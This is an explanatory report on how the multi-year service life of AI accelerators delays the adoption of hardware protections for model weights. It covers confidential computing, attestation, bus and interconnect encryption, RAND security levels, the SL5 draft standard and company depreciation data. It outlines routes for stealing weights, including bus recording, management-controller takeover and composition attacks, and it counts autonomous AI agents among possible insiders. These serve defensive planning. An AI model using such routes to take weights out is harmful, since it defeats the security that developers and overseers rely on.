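# How the service life of AI accelerators limits the adoption of hardware security features

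## Accelerator clusters and the security features built into them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google makes Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon makes Trainium chips. AI companies and cloud providers buy accelerators in large numbers, connect them into clusters and expect to run them for about four to six years. They use the clusters to train models and then to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

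A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are usually the main target for thieves in an accelerator cluster. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions. Encryption protects weights well on a disk or a network, but traditionally not during calculation, because the processor needs the unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing is the general name for hardware that protects data during calculation too. The chip works inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose contents the machine's operator and system software cannot read or alter, and it produces signed evidence of this that people elsewhere can check.

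Chip designers decide much of an accelerator's security hardware long before a customer installs the chip. An operator can load new software onto an accelerator at any time but cannot add an encryption circuit to it. How quickly a new security feature spreads through a company's fleet of accelerators therefore depends partly on how quickly the company replaces old chips with new ones.

### One server in a cluster

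A cluster consists of many servers of the same kind. Each server has a host, made up of one or more ordinary processors (CPUs) with their own memory. The host runs an operating system and, in most clouds, a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine into virtual machines for different customers. The host sends work and data to the accelerators, often eight of them, over the PCI Express (PCIe) bus, a general-purpose connection also used for network cards and disks.

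The host's memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, so a technician with the right probe can reach the wires. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the manufacturer stacks and seals in the same package as the processor (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, draft for NIST, the US standards agency). An attacker has to open the package to probe the connection between an accelerator and its memory.

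The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so operators spread each model over many chips, which constantly exchange data over an interconnect. The interconnect uses dedicated links such as NVIDIA's NVLink within a server or rack, and a fast network such as InfiniBand between racks.

Most servers also contain a small computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own memory and network port, and it works whether or not the host's operating system is running. Technicians who look after thousands of machines depend on it. In the manufacturer's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) compare logging in to this controller to plugging a screen and keyboard into the server. The login also gives control of the power supply and of firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control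 it. Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses that researchers have found in these controllers, including leaked credentials and remote interfaces that let an outsider take over the controller and move from there to the host.

### The path of the weights

Suppose a company wants to serve its trained model to customers. The weights begin as an encrypted file in storage, with the key in a separate key-management system. A server fetches the file over the network, still encrypted. Up to this point, the protection is ordinary and does not depend on the age of the accelerators.

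In a conventional server, software on the host obtains the key, decrypts the weights file in the host's memory and prepares the weights for transfer. Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can copy the unencrypted weights at that point, or later if the software keeps a copy.

The driver, the host software that operates the accelerator, then sends the weights unencrypted across the PCIe bus. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that instruments for recording PCIe traffic are common throughout the industry because engineers need them to debug new hardware.

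The weights then stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the model runs, which may be months. The sealed package keeps probes away, but without special protection, a hypervisor on the host can read the accelerator's memory as well as its own. Guo and Tomlinson add that on shared machines, if nobody clears the memory after a job, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

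From memory the weights pass into the compute cores, which multiply ordinary, unencrypted numbers. No feature described below changes this.

The remaining place is the interconnect, which carries mostly intermediate results during inference. During training, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the traffic between accelerators and between servers includes parameter updates and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model. Operators save checkpoints often because some piece of hardware fails every day in a large AI data centre. Each save can send the weights from the accelerator through the bus and the host's memory to storage. Inference moves the weights along the same path in the other direction once, when the model loads, while training sends them to storage repeatedly for weeks.

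### Who might take them

A remote intruder has no account or physical access, and breaks in over the network using stolen passwords or software flaws. The intruder must then get from an employee's laptop or a public service to a server that holds unencrypted weights. An intruder with an ordinary user's rights on that server may find little to read, but one with administrator rights can read both the host's memory and the accelerator's.

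An insider with administrator rights starts at that point. This person can log in to the host and the management controller, install software and replace firmware, and has legitimate reasons to do all of it. Guo and Tomlinson count employees, contractors and administrators as insiders. They also include AI agents, because these now act autonomously inside the data centre.

A state with physical access can do whatever the insider can and can also attack the hardware directly. Its technicians can record bus traffic, fit an interposer (a thin device between a chip and its socket that copies the signals), or open a chip's package in a laboratory. They may also tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre.

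RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each level can likely stop: amateurs at SL1, professional opportunists at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations by leading state-backed groups at SL4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

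RAND's security levels match the three attackers above only loosely. A remote intruder can be a teenager or an intelligence service, and RAND puts insiders and outside criminals together at SL3 because robust defence against either costs about the same. RAND also observes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. The insider is therefore the most useful test case for a chip's security features.

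RAND's security scheme first includes confidential computing at SL4, "when available". In mid-2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was a strategic next step, feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Hardware protection suits model weights because they are a large file, terabytes for the biggest models, that an organisation can keep in a few known places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scheme to research ideas, which better chips protect much less because people can reveal them in a short conversation.

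### The protective features

The firmware on an accelerator controls its memory, its links and any encryption it has, so an insider who can install a doctored version can disable the chip's other security features. A root of trust, a small part of the chip fixed at manufacture, prevents this. It holds a secret identity key and checks the first code to run. Each piece of firmware then has to pass a signature check before it starts, which is called verified or secure boot. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware in NVIDIA's recent chips also blocks any change to firmware between loading and the next reset. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip also needs a way to reject versions that the manufacturer has withdrawn. NVIDIA added this in the generations before the H100, its first GPU to support confidential computing.

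Without attestation, a company that sends its weights to a distant data centre has only the operator's word that the server contains a genuine accelerator with its protections on. Attestation gives the company a signed report to check. As the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each piece of firmware and of important settings, stores the fingerprints where later code cannot overwrite them, and signs them with a key tied to its identity. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip, and compares the fingerprints with published reference values. It can then release the decryption key only if these checks pass, which keeps the weights from fake accelerators and from genuine ones whose owner has left the protection off. The signed report covers only some settings, because a GPU has too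 much internal state to measure all of it.

Isolation from the host addresses the exposure that an insider would find easiest to exploit, and it requires support from both the CPU and the accelerator. On the CPU, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. The accelerator sets aside a protected region of its own memory. One hardware firewall blocks the host from reading this region over PCIe, and another blocks neighbouring accelerators. Engines inside the chip can write data out of the region only if they encrypt it. NVIDIA's version also disables the debugging port and gives the management controller only anonymous health data. Without the CPU support, the weights still pass through host memory that the hypervisor can read, so the age of the host matters as well as the age of the accelerator.

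Manufacturers encrypt data on the bus between the CPU and the accelerator in one of two ways. With bounce buffers, the confidential virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a part of host memory that anyone on the machine can read, and the accelerator then fetches and decrypts them. With inline encryption, the PCIe ports at each end encrypt all traffic, and the accelerator reads protected memory directly. Inline encryption avoids the copying and runs faster, but the accelerator, the CPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. NVIDIA's scheme also attaches an authentication tag to each message, so the receiver rejects data that someone has altered or recorded and sent again.

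Bus encryption does not protect links that run directly between accelerators. Those links need interconnect encryption, which some chips with otherwise complete protection lack. When eight of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) work together in protected mode, the traffic on NVLink is unencrypted. All eight GPUs belong to a single virtual machine in this mode, so the gap should help a state with physical access far more than a remote intruder.

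CPUs with confidential computing encrypt the host's memory, whose modules are easy to reach. The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, and NVIDIA relies on the sealed package to defeat common tools such as interposers. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the design is meant to stop basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones. A laboratory with enough time could therefore still find unencrypted weights in the H100's memory, even with every protection on. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask chip makers for tamper protection inside the package.

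In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a USENIX conference talk, Egan (2025) named interconnects, device memory, and efficient attestation with key management as open problems in extending protection from CPUs to whole clusters of accelerators. These definitions describe what each feature should do, but chips vary widely in how fully they do it.

### What is in silicon and what is in software

Each feature has a part that the manufacturer sets permanently and a part that can change after sale. The table shows the usual division.

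| Feature | Fixed at manufacture | Can change after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and verified boot | Identity key, first boot code, circuits that lock firmware after loading | Later firmware, the list of withdrawn versions |
| Attestation | Signing identity, protected storage for fingerprints | Firmware that writes the report, reference values, the checking service |
| Isolation from the host | Firewalls on the ports, limits on what internal engines can write | Firmware settings that switch them on, the driver |
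| Bus encryption | Encryption engines, inline encryption in the PCIe ports | Bounce-buffer software, key exchange |
| Interconnect encryption | Encryption circuits in the links | Key exchange, configuration |
| Memory protection | Packaging, any encryption in the memory controller | Clearing memory between jobs |

Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by a vendor of confidential-computing software, describes the chip's identity key, a unique private key that NVIDIA burns into each chip's fuses, which are tiny connections that can be set once and never reset. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. A chip that left the factory without such a key cannot download one later. It could sign with a key stored in ordinary memory, but that signature would be only as trustworthy as the software protecting the memory.

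The right-hand column matters just as much. To make confidential computing work on the H100, NVIDIA had to add new circuits, write new firmware and microcode, add protected paths to its driver and set up the checking of attestation reports. The circuits went unused until that software was available. The table shows the usual case, but firmware can occasionally use an existing circuit for a purpose its designers did not intend.

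### From design freeze to retirement

The first delay to a security feature can come at the design freeze, when engineers stop adding circuits and prepare the chip for manufacture. A feature that misses the freeze by even a month is delayed by the whole interval between two generations. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that customers must approach manufacturers while the architecture is still open because they cannot influence it afterwards. NVIDIA's security engineers asked for the necessary features late in the H100's hardware development, and the design teams found a way to fit them in. Had the design teams refused, the features would have had to wait for a later generation.

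After the design freeze, the manufacturer makes samples, tests them and corrects faults before any customer receives the new chip. Volume delivery takes even longer because factories have to raise output and buyers wait for their orders or for a building with enough power. Meanwhile, the manufacturer usually keeps selling the older model, and each older chip sold during this period starts a full service life (the time from installation to retirement) without the new feature.

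Software support can arrive well after the chip. According to Edgeless Systems, the H100 reached the market in late 2022 but had no software for confidential computing until July 2023. NVIDIA first offered that software as a private preview and later made it generally available for virtual machines with a single GPU. *Confidential Compute*, NVIDIA's index of its posts, lists the general release under 25 April 2024, so buyers of the earliest chips waited roughly a year and a half for a supported product. Host software took even longer, and Ubuntu's *Run Confidential AI Workloads on NVIDIA® H100 Tensor Core GPU* presented support for the H100 alongside Intel's TDX as a technical preview in Ubuntu 25.04, more than two years after the chip appeared. The pattern seems to have recurred with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described inline bus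 encryption as a future alternative that would come once suitable CPUs, firmware and drivers were in place.

Operators decide whether to activate these features. On the H100, activation requires changing a setting that the chip keeps when the power is off, then resetting the chip, which wipes its memory. Operators also need a CPU with the necessary features and have to rebuild their virtual machines around those features. Engineers lose the performance counters they use to tune programs, unless they choose a development mode that leaves the counters readable and records this in the attestation report. Many operators may decide that a feature they already own is not worth the trouble. It is therefore useful to distinguish a fleet's protected share, the part of its computing capacity that supports a given feature, from the part where the feature is switched on.

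The last step in adopting a hardware security feature is retiring the last chip without it, which can happen years after the feature ships. Suppose a chip with a new feature ships at the start of 2027, its manufacturer sells the older model until the end of that year, working software for the feature appears in mid-2028, and operators keep chips for five years. Nobody can use the feature before mid-2028, even on new chips they already own, and some accelerators without it will run until the end of 2032. The software delay affects only when protection can begin, while a longer service life only postpones the retirement of the older chips.

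Between those dates, the operator has a mix of chip generations with different security features. A company with enough new chips for its most valuable model could keep that model's weights off the older chips, and so protect the weights years before it retires its last old accelerator.

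## Three views on how much chip lifetimes hold security back

Views differ on how much it matters that chips without a new security feature can stay in use for years after its release. Security engineers who plan for attacks by leading states argue that a company must decide on its protections before it buys accelerators, because it will use those accelerators for years. A second view, based mostly on market data, is that companies will add and replace chips so fast that new features spread without special effort. Some security researchers would instead put much of the protection outside the chips, in the network, the building and the rules about which models run where.

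### Settling protection before the purchase

The SL5 Task Force has made the most detailed case for deciding early. In this non-profit effort, founded in March 2025, engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists prepare for attacks at the top level (SL5) of RAND's five-level scale. In version 0.1 of the group's standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company should be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to, but need not work at it from the start. An earlier project page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave a target of three to six months.

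The group plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It expects such attacks once a company's models can do most AI research by themselves, because a state that stole those models could use them to speed up its own research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, which presumably explains the target's timing. The Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the default path, automated research will probably arrive before SL5.

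Much of the argument depends on what a company can do in the six months. It can change settings, replace keys and move models between buildings. It cannot design a chip, and it would struggle to order, receive and install a new generation. Anything that takes longer has to be in place already, so the draft covers only work with long lead times, such as secure buildings, hardware purchases and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues write that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". An accelerator installed in early 2025 and kept for five years will still be running in early 2030, after the target date.

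The draft's hardware demands apply to accelerators inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks where a company trains and runs its most sensitive models. Some of them go well beyond what the H100 offers:

- Each accelerator has its own identity key from the factory and keeps its working keys in a secure store that the host cannot read. Accelerators check one another's identity before they exchange data, without relying on the host to vouch for them.
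- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may reach, and an administrator with full control of the host cannot override the decision. It cuts off the host before decrypting incoming data and finishes encrypting its results before it lets the host back in.
- The links between accelerators encrypt everything in hardware.
- The accelerator runs only signed code. This covers the individual programs that make up a calculation as well as the firmware.
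- Tamper protection covers the compute cores and the memory, where the weights are unencrypted, and the chip may erase its secrets if it detects an attack. The manufacturer also guards against tampering during design and production.

Signatures alone do not make the code safe, because an intruder who controls the host could run approved operations in an unapproved order and move data out in steps that each look harmless. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could check the sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. Or the company could combine many operations into a few large programs, verify that they leak nothing, and allow only those programs to run. Combining operations complicates the software but needs no help from the chip's manufacturer, so at least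 part of this demand may not depend on a chip's age.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet the full list. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A company that bought only the latest NVIDIA chips in 2025 would therefore still not meet the full list.

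For that reason, Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to approach manufacturers before the design freeze and to write the features into purchase contracts. They also want buyers to test a sample of the chips on delivery, to check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proof and that the chips refuse unsigned firmware.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues for the same early start as a matter of national policy. Nevo was the lead author of the RAND report that defined the five levels. If US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, Nevo writes, the country would "still be years away" from being able to do it. The essay proposes developing the necessary tools now, over two to three years, without requiring anyone to deploy them all. Nevo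 argues that creating this option does not slow AI development.

Nevo doubts that companies would build the option unprompted. A foreign state might plant a backdoor for use in a war, for example, and the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also loses ground to rivals that do not. The proposal therefore gives much of the work to government:

- Agencies would release anti-tamper technology that the US has kept to itself, and would set up laboratories for attacking AI hardware.
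- The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund secure components until they work outside the laboratory.
- The defence or energy department would build small pilot data centres that run trained models but do not train large new ones. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model whose importance became clear only after training.

Nevo separates developing a protection from deploying it. This works for a vetting procedure or a building design, which can wait until someone needs it, but a security circuit protects nothing until chips that contain it are installed. Keeping the option to use such a circuit means buying the protected accelerators years ahead and perhaps leaving their security features switched off. The emergency shelters are the only part of the proposal that addresses this problem, since equipping a small shelter with the right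 chips would cost much less than replacing a whole fleet.

Evidence from industry is mostly about cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* promotes a testing company's services, but its reasoning about design is sound. Engineers can fix a gap they find on paper in a few meetings, but fixing it in a finished chip is expensive, if they can fix it at all. The article describes a specification that the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre hardware designs, published in January 2026. It requires accelerators to have a root of trust, to reject withdrawn firmware, and to use firmware signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. A chip whose permanent boot code can check only older signatures cannot fully comply through an update.

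*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, extends the argument to whole data centres. In it, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich write that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some features are possible only then.

None of these sources measures how long a missing feature takes to arrive. Practitioners judge that hardware security takes years, but the H100 is a partial counterexample because its designers added confidential computing late. The SL5 draft's statement about retrofitting also covers buildings and staff, so it does not isolate the delay that chips cause. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. If they are not, even a company that follows the draft closely will need other protection in the meantime.

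### Counting on growth

The case for waiting relies mostly on growth figures and estimates that accelerators lose their value within a few years. The people who publish these numbers write about markets and make no claims about security, but the numbers still support an argument for waiting.

Companies buy new accelerators for speed and get the security features with them, so nobody has to retire a working chip early or persuade a finance department to pay for security. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich report that US data-centre operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% from 2022 to 2024 and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it on AI data centres. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, some analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend more than a trillion dollars a year by 2027. If spending grows that fast, chips from before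 2023 will soon be a small share of the total.

New chips also do more work than old ones. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a GPU from NVIDIA's Rubin generation performs 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second during inference, compared with 20 quadrillion for its predecessor, Blackwell. A fleet with equal numbers of each would get about 71% of its inference capacity from Rubin. Memory bandwidth per chip rises from about 8 to about 22 terabytes a second, and NVLink bandwidth doubles. The largest models benefit most from these improvements, so a company would have good commercial reasons to put its most valuable weights on its newest chips. Those weights could then move to better-protected hardware well before the company upgrades the rest of its fleet.

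Shorter chip lifetimes would speed up the adoption of hardware security features. An operator that retires accelerators after three years removes its unprotected ones twice as fast as one that keeps them for six.

The main weakness of this argument is that growth spreads only the features that manufacturers have already built. If a generation has no tamper protection for its compute cores, buying a million more of those chips adds none. Purchases can even make the problem worse, because today's new chips will be old when the next feature arrives. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich draw this conclusion from the same spending figures. They argue that the present is an especially important time to act, because operators are building at record speed and what they build is not on track to withstand the most capable states. Which reading is right depends partly on whether growth continues. If purchases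 slow down after a large round of buying, the last big generation will make up most of the fleet for years.

Organisations may also leave the security features they own unused. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, 18% in production and 57% in pilots. The survey was by IDC, a market research firm, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. It shows interest, but it is weak evidence about how many AI accelerators run with their protections on, because many of the organisations may use the technology only on ordinary processors.

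### Protecting the surroundings

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that the effort to reach SL5 was "probably about three years late". There was no time to move the hardware supply chain to the United States, so companies would need compensating controls, which are measures that make up for a weakness nobody can remove soon. An accelerator without modern protections is such a weakness, and the measures around it can be much newer than the chip.

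A thief has to get the weights out of the building as well as out of the chip, which is hard because the files are so large. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich call weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason. An operator that cannot protect every chip may still be able to monitor the data leaving the building.

A company can do a good deal quickly to guard against criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue, that address 31 routes of attack. The controls are designed so that a company can put them in place step by step within six to 12 months, far less than the service life of an accelerator. RAND's scheme does not call for confidential computing until SL4, so a company with older chips should be able to reach SL3, though that level is not meant to stop a leading state.

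RAND researchers believe that the approach can also work against leading states, within limits. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that components behave as specified. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart had listed whether inference could continue at SL5 at all as an open question. RAND argues that operators can build such facilities today with proven technologies.

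These centres are less flexible because their software is fixed, they have few outside connections and hardly anyone may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. They would also not cover training, when weights are sent to storage most often. An operator could not convert an existing hall just by changing its rules. The components exist, but the buildings have yet to be built, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

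The SL5 draft also relies heavily on protections outside the chip. Thiergart and colleagues would cut the whole SL5 network off from the internet and physically limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Only tested and signed software may run inside the enclave, and engineers may not write code there interactively. Shielded racks would weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, so that nobody outside can reconstruct data from them. None of these measures needs a new accelerator, but the draft requires them in addition to better chips. The limit on outgoing data assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and the draft calls for other controls if it isn't.

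An outer defence can fail if it misses one cable. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) considers a data centre with untrusted chips, where inspectors under a future AI treaty would want to know what a country's accelerators are doing. They could fit devices that intercept traffic between servers, but the devices would work only if they caught all or almost all of it. Guards against weight theft have much the same problem, because a server's management controller has its own network port. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich therefore treat management networks and hidden channels, as well as the main network, as routes by which weights could escape.

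An operator can also keep the most valuable weights off its weaker machines. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one way to enforce this, which OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released as a developer preview. The model's builder sets conditions for the hardware that may run it. A key-management service then releases the decryption key only to a server whose CPU and, if required, GPU pass attestation. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

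OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Its public test suite of 91 cases uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing it confirms the program's logic but does not test the hardware. The service also cannot detect an attacker who has extracted a genuine signing key from a chip. A rule like this still needs some accelerators with good protections, but it lets older ones do less sensitive work.

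Some older accelerators may be able to take part in confidential computing with help from the host. A paper on confidential inference from the AI company Anthropic distinguishes accelerators with built-in support from setups that connect an accelerator to a protected environment on the CPU. Since operators can buy hosts separately, they could in principle upgrade that part of the protection without replacing the accelerators.

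US guidance currently leans towards securing the surroundings of AI chips rather than the chips themselves. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich complained that no security standard existed for AI data centres, and in July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson published their draft guidance for NIST. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that the draft is voluntary and places more of the security measures on data-centre operators than on their customers or model owners. Operators control buildings, networks and staff, but they do not design chips.

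Outer protections are weakest against insiders. A technician with legitimate access to the racks has already passed the fences, the vetting and most of the network controls. If the accelerator is old, little else prevents that person from reaching unencrypted weights. Nevo gives this as a particular reason to improve the hardware.

### Questions of fact

Several disagreements about chip lifetimes are about facts that someone could check, such as how long operators keep accelerators and how quickly newer ones take over the work. If operators retire chips after three or four years and keep buying more, an unprotected generation soon shrinks to a small part of the fleet. If they keep chips for six years and fleet growth slows, the same generation could supply much of their computing into the 2030s.

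The number of new chips a company needs also depends on how much of its fleet has to handle the most sensitive weights. Only chips that receive those weights can leak them, though a single poorly protected one is enough. The SL5 draft's requirements for accelerators apply only inside the Weight Enclaves, and it lets experiments and less capable models run outside them. A company that can train and serve its best model on a tenth of its fleet therefore needs far fewer new chips than one that must use its whole fleet.

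Chip makers' documents and independent tests can show which features a manufacturer can add after sale, and whether the newest chips have the features that the SL5 draft requires. Growth helps only with features that are already on sale. Researchers may also find flaws in protected chips that no update can repair, and a company could then lose protection it had already paid for.

It is still unclear whether operators using external protection can find and monitor every route data could take out, and whether models will stay much larger than the data that has to leave. A limit on outgoing data becomes less effective if models produce more output or thieves learn to compress weights well.

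Finally, how much chip lifetimes matter depends on when companies need the protection. If the danger becomes acute in 2028, they will mostly have to face it with chips they already own or have on order. If it comes in the mid-2030s, manufacturers will have had time to design several more generations, and operators will have retired nearly everything in service today.

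## How long accelerators stay in service

People who argue about how quickly accelerators turn over often mean different things by a chip's life. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner depreciates it. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it costs more to own and run than it earns. Its service life ends when the owner retires it.

Only service life determines which security features remain in a fleet. A fully depreciated accelerator that loses money every month can still leak a model's weights, as long as someone keeps loading models onto it. The other lifetimes mainly help predict when owners will retire their chips. Accounting life is the easiest to find because listed companies must disclose it.

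### Depreciation periods

A company that buys an accelerator for $30,000 and expects to use it for six years normally records a yearly cost of $5,000, called depreciation. If the company assumes four years instead, depreciation rises to $7,500 a year and reported profit falls. The largest cloud companies own so many servers that changing the assumed service life by a few months can move their quarterly profits by billions of dollars.

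Under US accounting rules, each company depreciates its equipment over its own estimate of how long it will benefit from it. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that this estimate can differ from both the economic and the physical life, and that two companies can properly reach different figures for the same hardware. One may train models around the clock, which heats the chips, while another does lighter inference work or has better cooling. A company that wants to change its estimate needs evidence that its auditor will accept.

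Large technology companies kept lengthening their useful-life estimates between 2020 and 2024, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), an article by the same accounting writer. The table lists the changes at five companies. Its sources include Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and edgar.tools (2026), which reproduce text from company filings, and Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025), which compares annual reports.

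| Company | Changes since 2020 | Latest period for servers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Four years to five (January 2022), then six (January 2024); some equipment back to five (January 2025) | Five to six years (end of 2025) | Hudson Labs, edgar.tools |
| Microsoft | Four years to six (July 2022) | Two to six years (June 2026) | Hudson Labs, Microsoft |
| Meta | Four to five years, then 5.5 for most servers (January 2025) | 5.5 years (2025) | Hudson Labs |
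| Alphabet | Lengthened from four years between 2022 and 2024 | Six years (late 2025) | Usvyatsky, Clapham |
| Oracle | Four years to five (mid-2022), then six (mid-2024) | Six years (late 2025) | Clapham |

To explain the longer periods, Amazon cited better hardware, software and data-centre design in 2022, and Microsoft cited software that let it run its equipment more efficiently. These estimates covered all servers, at a time when many data centres consisted mostly of ordinary processors. Usvyatsky thinks companies then applied the same figures to fleets with a growing share of GPUs. A six-year period is therefore partly an estimate for ordinary servers, which makes it weaker evidence of how long accelerators last than it appears.

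Amazon is the exception, having cut the useful life of "a subset" of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon attributes the cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. In the same month as Amazon's cut, Meta extended the useful life of its equipment by six months, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. Clapham found it odd that Meta's six-month change had a larger effect than Amazon's twelve-month change, because Amazon owns far more equipment.

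One possible explanation is that Amazon's subset is fairly small. Shortening the life of new equipment from six years to five raises its yearly cost by one-thirtieth of the purchase price. An increase of $1.4 billion would correspond to about $42 billion of equipment, roughly a quarter of the $172 billion of servers and networking gear on Amazon's books at the end of 2025. The estimate is crude because equipment that arrived during the year added less than a full year's cost, which makes the true subset larger, while equipment already a few years old added more than one-thirtieth of its price, which makes it smaller. Even so, the five-year period probably covers a minority of Amazon's servers.

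Filings from 2026 show no general move to shorter depreciation periods. Usvyatsky predicted in December 2025 that companies with six-year estimates would follow Amazon in shortening them, but Microsoft still gave two to six years in its annual report for the year to June 2026. That range covers everything from network switches to GPU servers, so the figure for accelerators is unclear. The longer period Microsoft announced in July 2026 applies to its buildings, which went from 15 years to 25 (CFO Dive, 2026). Among smaller operators, Hudson Labs found several recent changes, nearly all to longer periods. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, and Fastly, which runs a content-delivery network, both went from five years to six.

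If owners keep equipment for as long as they assume, accelerators bought now will stay in service into the 2030s. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company pays for land, power, chips and servers six to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. He expected much of the 2026 spending to earn revenue in 2027 and 2028. With a life of five to six years, equipment that enters service in those two years would leave service between 2032 and 2034, with the security circuits its designers chose before 2026.

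### Retirements and failures

Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire certain servers and networking equipment before the end of their accounting life, according to Clapham. This cost about $920 million in the fourth quarter and was expected to cost a further $0.6 billion in 2025. Amazon cited the pace of AI development, the same reason it gave for shortening the accounting life. The $1.5 billion total is small compared with the $113 billion of servers and networking equipment it owned at the end of 2024, although the retired machines must have cost more than that when new. Amazon did not specify whether they contained accelerators. They may have been ordinary servers that took up space and power the company wanted for AI.

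Other equipment outlasts its accounting life. Amazon's table of property includes the original cost of equipment that it has fully depreciated, according to edgar.tools. Owners have a reason to keep such machines, because they now reduce profits only through the costs of electricity, space and repairs.

Microsoft's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much equipment it retires in a year. A company keeps a running total of depreciation on the property it still owns, and subtracts an item's depreciation when it disposes of the item. Microsoft recorded $34.3 billion of depreciation in the year to June 2026, but its running total rose by only $25 billion. The $9.3 billion difference is mostly depreciation on property that Microsoft disposed of, though currency movements also affect it. If that property was all fully depreciated servers, Microsoft retired about 7% of the $132.8 billion of servers,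 network equipment and software it owned at the start of that year.

That stock of equipment grew by $83 billion over the same year, so roughly a tenth of Microsoft's purchases replaced old equipment and the rest added to the stock. A company can therefore spend heavily on new hardware without throwing out much of the old. The calculation cannot establish how long today's accelerators will last, because Microsoft bought most of them too recently.

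Failures remove some chips earlier. A big enough fleet will have daily failures even if each chip is reliable, so Guo and Tomlinson's observation that some piece of hardware fails every day in a large AI data centre doesn't mean that accelerators wear out quickly. If an operator had 100,000 accelerators and 3% of them failed for good each year, it would lose about eight a day at first, and 83% of the original chips would still work after six years. At 9%, it would lose about 25 a day at first, and 57% would still work after six years.

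Failures could therefore shrink a generation considerably without removing it from the fleet. They would not necessarily improve the fleet's security either, because an operator repairing an eight-GPU server will usually install another GPU of the same model. The server's service life is therefore the one that matters for protecting the weights on it, and it can be longer than that of any chip in the server.

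### The dispute over economic life

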